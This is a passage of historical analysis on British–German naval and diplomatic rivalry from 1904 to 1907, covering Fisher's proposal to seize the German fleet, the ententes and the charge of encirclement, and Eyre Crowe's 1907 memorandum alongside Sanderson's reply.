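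Fear of a second Copenhagen also led the German army and navy staffs to plan to seize Denmark at the outbreak of war and hold the Belts, the Danish straits that lead into the Baltic. Alfred von Schlieffen, the army chief of staff, had other uses for the troops, but Wilhelm overruled him. The staffs' report accepted that Germany would have to violate Danish neutrality.

Arthur Lee, the Civil Lord of the Admiralty (a junior minister), caused the next alarm with a speech at Eastleigh at the start of February 1905. According to *The Times*, he said that the navy would "get its blow in first", before the enemy had time to read in the papers that war had been declared. Taken literally, Lee was describing a rapid strike after a declaration of war, not an attack without one, but this offered little comfort to anyone responsible for the German ships at Kiel.

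The Manawatu Times' *A Speech Which Hit* (1905), a cabled summary, reports how Berlin newspapers reacted to Lee's speech. The *Tageblatt* called it a threat of war in peacetime, the *Vossische Zeitung* wanted an explanation from the British Cabinet, and the *Post* expected Germany to redouble its naval efforts. The summary also reports Lee's statement that Britain had to watch the North Sea more anxiously and that the Admiralty had redistributed the fleet for that reason.

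Lee then wrote to the *Standard* that he had meant only that the fleet was ready for every emergency and had to treat all foreign naval powers as possible enemies. In a second speech, according to the Taranaki Daily News' *Anglo-German Misunderstanding* (1905), he said he had stated general principles and threatened nobody. Ernest Pretyman, the Secretary to the Admiralty, called the redistribution defensive and said it took account of other countries' navies "however friendly they might be", according to another cabled report, *Mr. Lee and Germany*. As the papers reported them, none of these explanations ruled out striking first. Arthur Balfour, the prime minister, privately thought the Germans "ludicrously sensitive".

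That summer Fisher arranged for the Channel Fleet to cruise in the Baltic. Sir George Clarke, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the Cabinet on strategy, warned that many Germans expected a sudden attack like the one on Copenhagen. The Cabinet considered cancelling the cruise but let it go ahead. The fleet passed through the Belts in close formation without local pilots, entered the German port of Swinemünde in heavy fog and anchored inshore of the German ships. Fisher told the historian Julian Corbett that he had arranged for someone to whisper his saying "Our drill ground should be our battle ground" in the Emperor's ear.

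The fear outlasted the crises that produced it. Early in 1907, a rumour that Fisher was coming caused panic in Kiel, and parents kept their children home from school.

### Fisher and the King

Fisher did suggest seizing the German fleet. It is harder to establish when he did so and whether he meant it.

In his 1927 memoirs, the journalist J. A. Spender recalled Fisher's story of a dinner with Edward VII in autumn 1904. Fisher said he had proposed going to Kiel, placing a British ship on each side of a German one, and telling it to come along quietly, as a policeman tells a drunk. The King answered, "My God Fisher, you must be mad." A letter from that December confirms that Fisher had raised the idea. Selborne wrote to Balfour that the Kiel proposal showed that Fisher's intellectual flaws were as great as his virtues, and added that Fisher "meant it" and had not said it to shock.

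Dunley thinks Selborne misjudged Fisher. The Admiralty's records contain not even a cursory study of such an attack, and Fisher made no serious attempt to persuade ministers of its benefits. He was famous for secrecy, yet he told the story to Spender, whom he had only just met. Dunley concludes that Fisher wanted it to reach Berlin and remind the Emperor how exposed his fleet was.

Fisher's memoirs, written in 1919, support Selborne. Fisher calls the seizure "simply a sagacious act", thinks it would probably have been bloodless, and laments that Britain had no Pitt or Bismarck to order it. But he places the conversation in 1907 or early 1908, and he may have raised the idea more than once. He is also careless with facts that help his case. He writes that in May 1907 Britain had seven dreadnoughts, battleships of a new all-big-gun type, "ready for battle". In a letter to the King from later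 that year, which he prints a few pages earlier, he includes the same seven in a total of ships "built and building". He had long predicted the war, so once it was over he had good reason to present an old provocation as a lost opportunity.

Ministers did not adopt the idea, whichever account of Fisher's motives is right. Fisher himself says it was "discarded". As First Sea Lord, he could move squadrons and alarm people in conversation, but he could not start a war without the Cabinet.

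### Separate settlements and the charge of encirclement

During these alarms, Britain was settling its disputes with one power after another. In January 1902 it made an alliance with Japan in response to Russian expansion in East Asia. Each ally promised to stay neutral if the other fought one power and to help if the other fought two. In April 1904 Britain reached an entente with France, which settled disputes over Egypt, Morocco, Newfoundland and Siam but was not an alliance.

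In May 1905, at Tsushima, the Japanese destroyed the Russian fleet that had fired on British trawlers. Tirpitz had counted on other navies to exploit British losses in a war with Germany. Russia could no longer do this, and France had become less likely to.

Bülow's government tried to break the entente over Morocco. On 31 March 1905 Wilhelm spoke at Tangier in support of Moroccan independence, challenging the French, who regarded the country as their sphere of influence. The Germans demanded that the French foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, resign, and he did so in June. Holstein joked that the French were beginning to realise that "the English ships have no wheels". The German army could threaten France by land, where the British navy could not stop it.

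Fisher wanted Britain to back the French. He wrote to Lord Lansdowne, the foreign secretary, that a German port in Morocco would be a grave threat and that this was a "golden opportunity" to fight Germany with France as an ally. He claimed that the two fleets could have the German fleet, the Kiel Canal and Schleswig-Holstein within a fortnight. But he admitted to a Foreign Office official that the danger from such a port was "all rot". Lansdowne passed Fisher's letter on to Balfour with amusement, although he also wanted to support the French more firmly.

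In October 1905 the newspaper *Le Matin* published what it presented as Delcassé's revelations, reporting that Britain had promised to seize the Kiel Canal and land 100,000 men in Schleswig-Holstein if Germany attacked France. Lord Sanderson, the chief official at the Foreign Office in 1905, wrote in 1922 that Britain had made no such promise and had only warned Germany that it might not remain indifferent to an attack on France over the entente. The Spectator (1928) reported that Lansdowne agreed with this recollection. But neither government issued an official denial in 1905, and the German General Staff used the story as the setting for its war game that year.

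The rumoured promise had not been made, but the rumour was close to what followed. *British Documents on the Origins of the War 1898-1914* (Gooch and Temperley, 1928) shows that British officers began talks with the French and Belgian staffs in January 1906 with the Foreign Office's full authority. Germany had meant the Moroccan crisis to separate Britain from France, but it led their soldiers to plan together. The powers met at Algeciras, also in January 1906, to settle the Moroccan question. Germany failed to isolate France there, and Wilhelm ordered his diplomats to broadly accept the French demands because the army's artillery and the navy were not fit for war.

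In August 1907 Britain reached an agreement with Russia over Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet. Greindl had written in July 1906 that he could see what Russia would gain from British friendship, but not what Britain would gain, unless it wanted to make enemies for Germany. In March 1907 he granted that everyone could welcome these settlements if they concerned only places such as Egypt, Persia and Tibet, but he thought that hatred of Germany lay behind them all. By June he had added a British understanding with Spain to the list, and he wrote that such agreements seemed to serve only to leave Germany out.

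The Reichstag debated the same suspicion in November 1906. The deputy Ernst Bassermann said that British policy was "doubtless aimed at penning Germany in", according to The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1906). Bülow was milder, saying in The Spectator's report that Germany could be on good terms with Britain despite the entente, as it had been with Russia despite Russia's alliance with France. But he also warned against any attempt to surround Germany. A Dutch account, *Von Bülow waarschuwt voor omsingeling* ("Von Bülow warns of encirclement"), reports that he spoke of a "ring of powers". The Spectator answered that Britain and France had agreed to stand together so that neither should be suddenly overwhelmed, and had no intention of attacking.

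British ministers described each settlement as a local matter. Sir Edward Grey, Lansdowne's successor, told the Commons in May 1906 that no agreement with Russia yet existed, but he welcomed a tendency to deal in a friendly way with questions "as they arise" (Hansard). In his *Memorandum on the present state of British Relations with France and Germany* (1907), Eyre Crowe, a senior clerk at the Foreign Office, denied that the entente had begun as a move against Germany, arguing that nobody in April 1904 had foreseen the complete defeat of Russia in the Far East.

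This is a fair account of how the settlements began. Britain had real disputes with France and Russia, some decades old, and would have had reason to end them even if Germany had owned no battleships. But by 1906 Grey also valued the settlements for their effect on Germany. Roads to the Great War's *From Entente Cordiale to Triple Entente* (2017) quotes his private view that Britain, France and Russia would be safe together: "If it is necessary to check Germany it could then be done." Greindl was therefore partly right about the purpose British policy served by then, though wrong about its origins.

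Grey also feared isolation. When he approved the military talks with France, he argued that if Britain stayed out of a war between France and Germany, the French would never forgive it and the Russians would see no point in an agreement over Asia. Britain would then be "left without a friend", and Germany would take advantage. His senior official, Charles Hardinge, thought that France, Germany and Russia would certainly combine. Their worry had some basis, because Wilhelm had signed a defensive treaty with the Tsar at Björkö in July 1905, largely to close the Baltic to the Royal Navy, though the Russian government soon abandoned it. Berlin saw encirclement in the policy that Grey intended as insurance against isolation, and each government's precautions gave the other further grounds for its fears.

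### How well founded the fear of attack was

*The Copenhagen Complex* (Steinberg, 1966) treated the German expectation of a pre-emptive strike as a subject in its own right. Dunley draws on it to argue that the fear was widespread, reached the top of the German government and navy, and partly shaped German naval strategy. The private letters and the Danish plan support this argument. In November 1904 Wilhelm told the Tsar that if the French learned of a Russo-German pact, they would inform London, and the British would attack at once and "make short work of my small fleet".

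Fisher was right about the strength of the two navies. An Admiralty document of August 1907, quoted by Fisher, listed 123 destroyers and 40 submarines for Britain, and 48 destroyers and one submarine for Germany. Fisher also told the King that Tirpitz had written in a secret paper that the Royal Navy was four times as strong as the German navy. Britain could probably have crippled the German fleet in these years, though attacking a defended harbour would have been more dangerous than Fisher's story about the policeman suggests.

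British officers also had plans for war with Germany. In 1905 the Admiralty drew up a scheme for landing a large force in Schleswig-Holstein. *The Royal Navy North Sea War Plan 1907-1914* (Clemmesen, 2014) describes a memorandum that Admiral Sir Arthur Wilson wrote with Fisher in 1907 on defeating Germany quickly by destroying its battle fleet in the North Sea. They meant it partly as an alternative to sending the army to the Continent. Both schemes were for use in a war, and neither shows that a British government intended to start one with a surprise attack. Fisher would surely have boasted of such a plan in 1919, when he was complaining that nobody had listened to him, if it had existed.

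Shortly before January 1906, Wilhelm told the financier Alfred Beit at Potsdam that England wanted war, though not the King and perhaps not the government, "but influential people like Sir John Fisher". He added that he understood Fisher's point of view and did not blame him. In January Edward VII sent Lord Esher, a courtier close to him, to see Beit, and Esher passed the account on to Fisher. Wilhelm was right to single out Fisher but overrated his power. The mistake was easy to make from Berlin, because Fisher was both talking of attack and moving the ships.

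If Dunley is right, Fisher encouraged Germany's mistaken fear of a British attack in order to keep the peace. Wilhelm's fear for his navy did help to restrain him at Algeciras, but it had also led him to seek a Russian alliance at Björkö, and it was a good argument for building more German ships.

British journalists suspected that the German authorities had manufactured the alarm for that purpose. In January 1905 the Berlin correspondent of the *Morning Post* reported that a war scare had been designed to enlarge the navy and that several of the Emperor's closest advisers had encouraged it. He relied on friends who claimed to have spoken to high officials. Taranaki Daily News' *Britain and Germany* (1905) printed his report above a cable from the next day, which partly blamed the *Army and Navy Gazette* for the scare and attributed the mobilisation at Kiel to manoeuvres.

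After Lee's speech, The Spectator (1905) accused the German government press of using it to argue for a bigger navy vote. The Spectator recalled that about ten years earlier, a translation of its own article on the unwisdom of German hostility to England had circulated throughout Germany with semi-official backing, as proof that the country needed a fleet. The politician Eugen Richter told the Reichstag that the Press Bureau must have had the article written in Germany and placed in the English paper. The Spectator was not sure which office was responsible in 1905, but Tirpitz's Imperial Navy Office had been supplying the newspapers with material since 1897.

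Tirpitz claims in his memoirs that in 1905–06 the Emperor, influenced by the Navy League, a pressure group for a larger fleet, wanted him to ask for a substantial increase. He says he resisted and offered his resignation, because he feared that a larger demand would bring a direct threat of war and that the navy could not absorb so many ships. The amendment, or *Novelle*, that he introduced in 1906 asked for the six large cruisers that the Reichstag had refused in 1900, and for money for dreadnoughts and for enlarging the canal between the North Sea and the Baltic. It passed easily. Tirpitz wrote after the war, when he wanted to appear moderate, but the bill's contents fit his account. He had intended to ask for the cruisers again since 1900, well before Fisher took office, and the alarms of 1904 and 1905 made it harder for the Reichstag to refuse.

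## The Crowe memorandum and Sanderson's reply, 1907

While many Germans feared that Britain was gathering allies against them, King Edward VII thought his own government was treating Germany unfairly. According to a later minute by the Foreign Office official Eyre Crowe, quoted in *The transformation of the Foreign Office 1900-1907* (Corp, 1976), the King repeatedly asked late in 1905 why Britain was so unfriendly to Germany and so eager to do whatever the French wanted. The Foreign Office told Crowe to explain the matter in a few pages, but he said that was impossible and took a year. His *Memorandum on the present state of British Relations with France and Germany*, dated 1 January 1907, runs to about 16,000 words. In it he explained why he thought other countries could tolerate British naval supremacy but Britain could not tolerate German naval supremacy.

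Crowe knew Germany better than most of his colleagues did. According to an essay by Eric Fleury and Holly James for Classics of Strategy, he had a German mother, went to school in Germany and France, and came to England only at eighteen. His wife was also German, and her uncle became chief of the German naval staff during the war. In 1906 Crowe was senior clerk in the department that dealt with Germany. His minutes from that year, which Corp prints, show that he had reached most of his conclusions before he wrote the memorandum. In May he noted that when Germany was friendly, it was usually asking for something. In June he read a German article predicting that John Bull would hasten to shake hands once Germany had an efficient fleet. Crowe wrote beside it that he had often heard this view from highly placed German officials. The prediction matched Tirpitz's hope that a fleet would give Germany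 political leverage, and Crowe wanted Britain to deny Germany that leverage.

### Why other countries might accept British supremacy

Crowe began with the entente with France and the crisis over Morocco, and asked whether the quarrel with Germany was a passing incident or the sign of a "deep-seated natural opposition". He looked for the answer in geography. Britain was an island with possessions overseas, so it could stay independent only as the strongest power at sea. Citing Mahan, he argued that sea power reached further than land power, because a maritime state was the neighbour of every country with a coast. A state supreme at sea therefore naturally inspired "universal jealousy and fear" and was always in danger of a general coalition against it. No country could hold out against such a coalition for long, least of all a small island that imported its food and did not train its whole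 people for war.

Crowe argued that Britain could escape this danger only by keeping its policy in line with what most other nations wanted. Above all they wanted independence, so Britain had a direct interest in defending it and was "the natural protector of the weaker communities". After independence they wanted freedom to trade, and a Britain that kept to free trade would worry them less than a protectionist country with the same navy. Crowe added that it had been "well said" that every country would like to be supreme at sea itself but, failing that, would rather England were supreme than any other state. He gave no evidence for this. The defence writer Spenser Wilkinson later remarked that Crowe's account of British policy was essentially a summary of Wilkinson's own book *The Nation's Awakening*.

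Foreigners could accept Crowe's argument without believing in British virtue, and this is its great merit. Crowe reasoned that a British government that threatened many countries at once would provoke a coalition it could not survive, and that because it knew this, its own interest would restrain it. A sceptic in Berlin could check most of the premises on a map. The argument also gives a reason for treating a supreme German navy differently from a British one. Germany already had the strongest army in Europe, and Britain had no comparable army. Crowe thought the rest of the world would have to combine against any state that had both the greatest army and the greatest navy.

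The restraint is weaker than Crowe made it sound, however, because he required British policy to serve the vital interests of "a majority, or as many as possible, of the other nations". A government can do that and still ruin a country outside the majority. Britain's settlements with Japan and France, and the one it was negotiating with Russia, made a hostile coalition less likely and so left Britain freer in its dealings with Germany. Germans described the policy Crowe prescribed for British safety as encirclement.

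Crowe also compared British supremacy only with the supremacy of another state, and did not consider a world in which no state was supreme at sea. He held that on land the only check on a predominant power was an equal rival or a league of states, and he wrote that British opposition to any would-be dictator of Europe was almost "a law of nature". A German who accepted this principle could apply it to the sea and conclude that the balance of power required a second great fleet.

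The Boer War is a partial test of Crowe's belief that an abuse of supremacy would unite other countries against Britain. Papers printed by Gooch and Temperley contain conflicting accounts of what the continental governments said to one another in 1899 and 1900. In December 1905 Louis Mallet of the Foreign Office recorded a conversation with Delcassé, the former French foreign minister, held in Paris about a month earlier. Delcassé claimed that the German Emperor and Bülow had urged France to join them in putting an end to British arrogance. Thomas Sanderson, who had been the senior official at the Foreign Office during the war, thought that Russia had proposed joint mediation and that Germany had declined. Lord Salisbury told Queen Victoria in April 1900 that he doubted whether France and Russia had ever really proposed a combination to Germany.

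If there was such talk, it supports Crowe's view that a supreme navy makes enemies. But no coalition formed, and Delcassé's explanation was distrust among Britain's rivals rather than any harmony between British policy and the wishes of mankind. He and the Russian foreign minister suspected that the Germans wanted to push France and Russia into an unfriendly act, then report it in London and claim a reward.

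### The Boer War, Egypt and the tariff

Britain's own record did not fit Crowe's two conditions well. In the Boer War it annexed two small independent republics, the Transvaal and the Orange Free State. Crowe discussed the war at some length, but only as an occasion for German misconduct. He noted that treaties had placed the Transvaal's foreign relations under British control. That is an argument against German interference there, but it does not justify annexing the country, and it does not apply to the Orange Free State. Crowe could have replied, correctly, that most nations had no vital interest in the fate of the Boers, but this means that the weaker communities could not count on Britain as their natural protector when Britain itself wanted their territory.

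British forces had occupied Egypt since 1882. Crowe described reforms there "for the sole benefit of the native population" and complained that other powers obstructed them. The *Letter from Eyre Crowe to Sir Francis Hyde Villiers* (Crowe, 1907), written seven weeks after the date of the memorandum, discusses the transfer of the diplomat Mansfeldt Findlay to Dresden because of the Denshawai incident. In June 1906 Egyptian villagers at Denshawai had clashed with British officers who were shooting pigeons, and a special court had four of the villagers hanged. This one case does not prove that the reforms were worthless, but Crowe knew of it, and he would not have accepted a German claim to rule another people purely for its own good.

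Britain still had free trade in 1907, but keeping it depended on elections. Joseph Chamberlain had been campaigning since 1903 for tariffs that would favour goods from the empire, and he had won over much of the Conservative party. The Liberals, who supported free trade, had won the election of January 1906. If a later government brought in tariffs, other countries would lose one of Crowe's two reasons for tolerating British supremacy, while Britain would still have its fleet. Crowe wrote that people tended to overlook this side of the free-trade question, so he may have meant the passage partly as a warning to tariff reformers.

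A German merchant also could not tell from free trade in peacetime what the Royal Navy would do in war. Crowe described the search of neutral ships during the Boer War as an ancient right that Britain had generously waived to please Germany. But Sanderson recalled that British warships had seized three large German mail steamers almost at the same time and thoroughly searched two of them without finding anything to justify it. If another country had done this to Britain, he wrote, the British would certainly have called it intolerable.

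### Prussia and the blackmailer

Crowe then asked whether Germany was the kind of state that Britain was bound to oppose. He treated the German Empire as the heir of Prussia, which he said had become a great power by deliberate conquest. Frederick the Great had seized Silesia in peacetime and joined in the first partition of Poland, and his successors had taken Schleswig-Holstein, Hanover and Alsace-Lorraine. Crowe admitted that other countries had made larger and bloodier conquests, but he thought Prussia's were distinctive because its rulers had planned them to make a small, weak state big. After 1871, he argued, Germans applied the same reasoning to the wider world, where Britain, France and even the Netherlands counted for more than Germany did. They concluded that Germany needed colonies and a fleet to become a world power, just as Prussia had needed territory to become a great power.

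Crowe then gave the supposed German case in an invented speech, in which a vigorous nation declares that the world belongs to the strong. Such opinions were common among German nationalists, but Crowe attributed them to the "whole mass" of the public. He also wrote warmly of German culture and administration, and called a powerful and healthy Germany a blessing to the world as long as it respected other nations. He feared that Germans sincerely believed their civilisation superior and would think themselves entitled to spread it by force, but he did not ask whether foreigners might say the same of the British.

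The longest part of the memorandum lists quarrels with Germany since 1884, when Bismarck began to acquire colonies. They concerned South-West Africa, Cameroon, New Guinea, Zanzibar, Samoa, the Congo, the Transvaal and China. Each time, according to Crowe, the German government began with a hostile act, and British ministers were indignant but gave way. Both sides then announced that their friendship was restored, and it lasted until the next German demand. In several cases, he wrote, Britain had withdrawn officials whom the Germans admitted were blameless, so that Germany could remove its own guilty official without embarrassment.

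Crowe thought Bismarck had tried to push Britain into the Triple Alliance of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy by showing how unpleasant life could be outside it. Bismarck had treated the smaller German states the same way before 1866, when most of them sided with Austria against him. Crowe thought Bismarck's successors kept up the bullying but forgot its purpose. He compared their conduct since 1890 to that of "a professional blackmailer", who makes vague threats, takes his payment and soon comes back for more. The victim's only remedy, he argued, was to refuse and accept the risk. France had behaved in much the same way, he wrote, until Britain stood firm against it at Fashoda on the Upper Nile in 1898. The two countries reached their entente six years later.

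Fashoda is an imperfect precedent for firmness toward Germany. The French became easier to deal with after backing down, but Britain did not win them over by firmness alone. In 1904 it gave them a free hand in Morocco in return for a free hand in Egypt. Crowe believed that Britain had no comparable dispute to settle with Germany, because it had already met practically every known German demand. On that view, firmness might earn German respect, but it could not lead to a bargain like the one that ended the quarrel with France.

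Some of the evidence for a German policy of disruption was good. On New Year's Day 1906 Heinrich von Tschirschky, who became German foreign secretary a few weeks later, told the British consul-general at Hamburg that Germany would try to frustrate any coalition between two states that might damage its interests or prestige. According to Corp, he added that the consul could report this home if he liked. But Wilson (1982), in *Isolating the Isolator*, argues that British officials collected examples of German behaviour that they could interpret as attempts to sow discord between Britain and other countries, and soon had enough to convince themselves that Germany was doing so systematically. Crowe's list is selective in this way, with almost no example of German cooperation that he did not treat as a trick or part of a bargain, and no example of a British provocation.

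### Two hypotheses and one policy

Crowe thought that only two explanations fitted the facts. Either Germany was "definitely aiming at a general political hegemony and maritime ascendency", which would eventually threaten Britain's existence, or it had no such clear ambition and was merely promoting its trade, culture and interests wherever it peacefully could. The second explanation left open whether great changes in the world would one day give Germany control of more territory.

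Crowe saw an obvious flaw in the first explanation, that Germany was planning to destroy British power. A government with that aim would have done everything it could to keep Britain friendly until it was ready to strike, and the German government had done the opposite. He also cited an article by the historian Hans Delbrück, who warned that Germany would meet the same overwhelming coalitions as Louis XIV and Napoleon if it tried to extend its frontiers. Crowe inferred that influential Germans had considered such a plan, and that responsible statesmen knew it was impracticable. The second explanation was that German policy was confused, with an erratic Emperor setting the tone. Crowe thought this too would account for most of the facts.

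Crowe did not decide whether German policy was deliberate or drifting. He argued that a drifting policy might at any stage turn into a deliberate one, and that if Germany came to dominate Europe by drift, its position would be as great a menace as if it had planned the result. He therefore concluded that the same British policy was right in either case.

A government does not need to know which of two situations it faces if one policy is better in both, but this reasoning works only if the policy does not affect which situation arises. Crowe himself said that drift could turn into design, and German leaders who had no plan to challenge Britain might form one if they met British resistance everywhere. He recognised this danger in the case of the fleet, warning that British dictation would make the Germans more determined to build. He did not consider whether the "unbending determination" he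 recommended everywhere else might have the same effect.

It is also hard to say what Germany could have done to reassure Crowe. He expected a Germany with a secret plan to be charming, so he took its rudeness as evidence against such a plan, but also as the behaviour of a blackmailer. Politeness would have been consistent with innocence, a plot, or a blackmailer's pause between demands. When relations grew calmer after the Moroccan crisis, Crowe credited British firmness. He allowed that German ministers might be honest in denying any aggressive plan. But he argued that states do not as a rule announce their designs on their neighbours, so professions of benevolence were not "conclusive evidence for or against" hidden intentions. He also thought that even honest assurances might prove impossible to keep.

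Crowe did not apply this sensible rule to his own country. He wrote that England sought no quarrels, would never give Germany cause for legitimate offence, and did not want to diminish any existing German right. He wanted Britain to announce as authoritatively as possible that it would not stand in the way of Germany's peaceful expansion, and thought this would do more than anything else to improve relations. A German official who shared his view of professions would have disregarded the announcement and continued to judge Britain by its fleet. If a dominant position is a menace however a country acquired it, Britain's dominance at sea was a menace too.

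Crowe's defenders can fairly reply that his policy depended on German actions and did not require Britain to judge German intentions. Britain was to be courteous and helpful as long as Germany respected existing rights, and to resist when it did not. Germany could therefore change how Britain behaved in any dispute by changing its own conduct. But it was difficult to decide when Britain should start resisting. Crowe's threshold was "the first sign of British or allied interests being adversely affected". Fleury and James, in the Classics of Strategy essay, object that he gave no criteria for telling a harmful German move from an innocent one. His wording could cover almost any German gain, including one at France's expense in a country where Britain had no stake.

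The strength of other countries mattered more to Crowe's general policy than anything the Germans did. He did not want Germany reduced to a weak power, because France and Russia might then dominate Europe and threaten the British Empire at least as much. Corp criticises him for saying too little about the collapse of Russian power in 1905, which had made Germany much more formidable. Corp also finds that the Foreign Office broadly agreed about Germany until Russia recovered in about 1913. If so, Russian rearmament did more to reopen the debate about Germany in London than good German behaviour could have done.

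### Crowe on the German fleet

Crowe wrote that Germany "would clearly be wise to build as powerful a navy as she can afford", whether or not she sought hegemony. This undermines his suggestion a few pages earlier that the hegemony theory was perhaps the only quite consistent explanation of Germany's persistence in building a powerful navy. If Germany would be wise to build the fleet even without that ambition, the fleet is not evidence that she had it.

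Crowe also held that Britain had no right to oppose the German naval programme. An independent state decided such matters for itself, he argued, and it would "ill become England with her large fleets" to tell another country what was good for it. He added that, apart from the question of right and wrong, any attempt at dictation would probably make the Germans persevere.

Crowe's alternative was to outbuild Germany. In what he called a parenthesis, he suggested that nothing would do more to convince the Germans that the race was hopeless than seeing Britain lay down two ships for every one of theirs. Unlike the two-power standard, this rule tied British building to Germany's alone, so Germany could reliably slow it by building less.

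A two-to-one advantage would also have defeated the risk theory on its own terms. In Lanchester's model, a fleet twice the size of its opponent loses only about 13 percent of its ships in destroying it, provided that the whole fleet can join the battle. Britain would still have led every other navy after such a victory, so the prospect of losses would hardly have deterred it.

A German who believed Crowe's assurances could tolerate this arrangement, but to one who did not, it meant that Germany could build whatever it liked and be no safer. Crowe expected the Germans to conclude that building was futile, but they could also conclude that Britain intended to keep them at its mercy permanently.

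### Sanderson's reply

Sanderson had retired early in 1906. His successor, Sir Charles Hardinge, gave him a copy of the memorandum, thinking it might interest him. Sanderson had helped carry out much of the policy that Crowe criticised. On 21 February 1907 Sanderson, by then a peer, completed a set of "Observations" in 28 numbered paragraphs. Hardinge passed them to Crowe, who wrote his answers in the margin. Gooch and Temperley print the observations and Crowe's answers side by side.

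Many of the exchanges concern details, and neither man was always right. Crowe had accused Bismarck of deceiving the British in 1884 about his colonial plans. Sanderson remembered no deception. He recalled that Bismarck had opposed colonies until he faced defeat in parliament, and had then changed his policy. Crowe replied that Bismarck had later claimed to have explained himself in a despatch that was never delivered. Corp, who reviews the later research, finds that Crowe was right about this but wrong to say that the German government had published the despatch at the time. Sanderson also denied that Germany had repeatedly pressed Britain to join the Triple Alliance after 1885. Crowe answered that he had seen papers from such a negotiation in 1901, including a draft treaty in Sanderson's handwriting.

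On other points they agreed about the facts but interpreted them differently. Sanderson explained that Germany had encouraged the Transvaal in the 1890s partly because it hoped for a share of Portugal's African colonies, and that it had abandoned President Kruger after Britain made a secret agreement with it about those colonies. Crowe wrote that this confirmed his theory of blackmail. Sanderson also said that the Germans liked to show how disagreeable they could be if they did not get their way, and Crowe noted that this was exactly what he had meant by the comparison to blackmail. But when Sanderson observed that Britain's defence of its own interests had often been very inconvenient to German ambitions, Crowe replied, "But surely this is not an offence, but a duty," a defence German officials could have made of most of the items on his list.

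Sanderson objected more generally that German policy was not an "unchequered record of black deeds". Germany had become a great power only 35 years earlier, after half a century of frustrated hopes for unity. He thought it natural for a nation flushed with success to be arrogant and impatient for recognition, and for a government with strong and discontented neighbours on both sides to be restless and scheming. He expected German manners to improve with time and public opinion to act as a restraint. Crowe saw no sign of this and thought it imprudent to plan on it.

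Sanderson wrote that if acquiring territory was immoral in itself, "the sins of Germany since 1871 are light in comparison to ours". He argued that a country that looked for gain in every change in the world was not much more open to criticism than one that saw every change as a threat and demanded compensation. To a foreigner who read the British newspapers, he wrote, the empire must seem like "some huge giant sprawling over the globe, with gouty fingers and toes", which screamed whenever anyone came near. He recalled a deputation from South Africa whose spokesman told Salisbury that the Germans were said to be good neighbours, but "we prefer to have no neighbours at all".

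Crowe wrote no comment beside this passage, although it bore directly on his claim that other countries preferred British supremacy to any alternative. Sanderson argued that a country with interests everywhere could act defensively in every case and still leave a newcomer nowhere to expand. He did not say that the British were insincere.

Sanderson advised consulting Germany early. He called it "a helpful, though somewhat exacting, friend", a hard bargainer and a most disagreeable opponent, and said it became disproportionately angry when ignored. He thought it was usually less trouble to bring the Germans into a discussion at the start, and tell them frankly how far Britain could go, than to face a sudden claim in the middle of a crisis. He argued that Britain should make no important concession without getting something in return. But "a great and growing nation cannot be repressed", and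 the Germans should not come to believe that Britain would oppose them wherever they tried to expand.

Crowe accepted the description of Germany as a friend and an opponent, and wrote that he quite agreed with most of the final paragraph and had said practically the same himself. His claim was partly true. Both men opposed making concessions without getting something in return, and both thought Britain should leave room for German trade and enterprise. They differed over what to do before a dispute began. Crowe thought there was nothing important to discuss with Germany, so a general understanding would have no basis. Sanderson thought the Germans' sense of being left out itself caused trouble, and that talking to them would reduce it.

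### Who read the two papers

On 28 January 1907 Sir Edward Grey called the memorandum "most valuable" and a helpful guide to policy, and directed that it go to the Prime Minister and four other Cabinet members: Lord Ripon, H. H. Asquith, John Morley and R. B. Haldane. Lord Fitzmaurice, the junior minister at the Foreign Office, had been friendlier to Germany than most of the officials. He praised Crowe's observations on free trade, as a Liberal minister might, and asked only whether Crowe had allowed enough for the Emperor's personality. He wrote that Wilhelm was "like a cat in a cupboard" and might jump out anywhere.

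Hardinge also sent copies to some diplomats, whose answers appear in Corp. Sir Frank Lascelles, the ambassador in Berlin and the leading advocate of good relations with Germany, entirely agreed with the conclusion, though he saw some merit in the other side on one or two points. Fairfax Cartwright, the minister in Munich and a critic of Germany, called the paper remarkable and its conclusions sound. In 1917 Crowe recalled that the memorandum had eventually gone to the King, who he believed had expressed satisfaction.

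Far fewer people read Sanderson's reply than Crowe's memorandum. Hardinge forwarded it to Grey on 25 February, remarking with some surprise that Sanderson had "taken up the cudgels for Germany". He did not intend to show it to Lord Lansdowne, the previous foreign secretary, or take it further. Fitzmaurice read it and joked that Crowe wanted Bismarck prosecuted, while Sanderson thought him only civilly liable. Grey wrote, "It may all come to rest now," and kept the original among his private papers. The Foreign Office did not print the reply for confidential circulation until September 1908, so the ministers who received Crowe's memorandum early in 1907 did so without the objections of the man who had run the office for more than a decade.

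### How much difference the memorandum made

Fleury and James describe two schools of opinion on Crowe in their Classics of Strategy essay. One sees him as a prophet who recognised the German danger before his government would act on it. The other holds that he helped create the danger by making hostility to Germany the settled attitude of the Foreign Office, and a German historian called him the office's "evil spirit". Fleury and James think both schools neglect Crowe's aim in 1907, which was to find a position that the whole office could accept. This would explain why he condemned past concessions but assured his readers that British policy had been honourable, and why he avoided choosing between his two hypotheses.

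Corp concludes that Crowe put into words a view that most of his colleagues already held, and doubts that the memorandum changed many minds. Earlier statements by Grey and Hardinge support him. In January 1903, almost three years before he became foreign secretary, Grey wrote privately that "Germany is our worst enemy and our greatest danger", and that he wanted closer relations with France and Russia. Hardinge hoped for a reconciliation with Germany in the summer of 1906 but had given up by October, when he called Germany the one disturbing factor in Europe. None of the readers whose comments survive in these papers said that Crowe had changed his view.

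Corp goes too far when he takes Sanderson's reply as proof that no serious disagreement remained. Sanderson shared Crowe's dislike of free concessions, but his advice on early consultation would have led to a different policy, and his picture of the British Empire as a giant challenged Crowe's account of how foreigners saw Britain. The disagreement ended partly because Hardinge and Grey did not pass the reply on.

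Crowe's memorandum could matter even if it changed nobody's mind. It gave people who already distrusted Germany a history, a memorable comparison, and an argument that they did not need to determine what Germany intended. That argument probably did the most to close the discussion, because readers who accepted it had little reason to look for evidence that Germany was harmless.

Even so, ministers did not fully follow Crowe's advice. He had warned that nothing was more likely to keep the Germans building than an attempt to tell them how many ships they needed. In his letter of 21 February 1907, the day Sanderson finished his reply, Crowe was already discussing Grey's disarmament proposals and who would represent Britain at the coming Hague peace conference.

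## The dreadnought race and the first talks on limits, 1906–1911

Crowe had advised ministers to outbuild Germany and not to argue with it about numbers. The Liberal government that took office in December 1905 at first did nearly the opposite. It built fewer ships than its predecessors had planned and asked Germany to slow down as well. Meanwhile, a new type of battleship, the dreadnought, was forcing both countries to start counting their battleships again almost from zero.

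### What HMS Dreadnought changed

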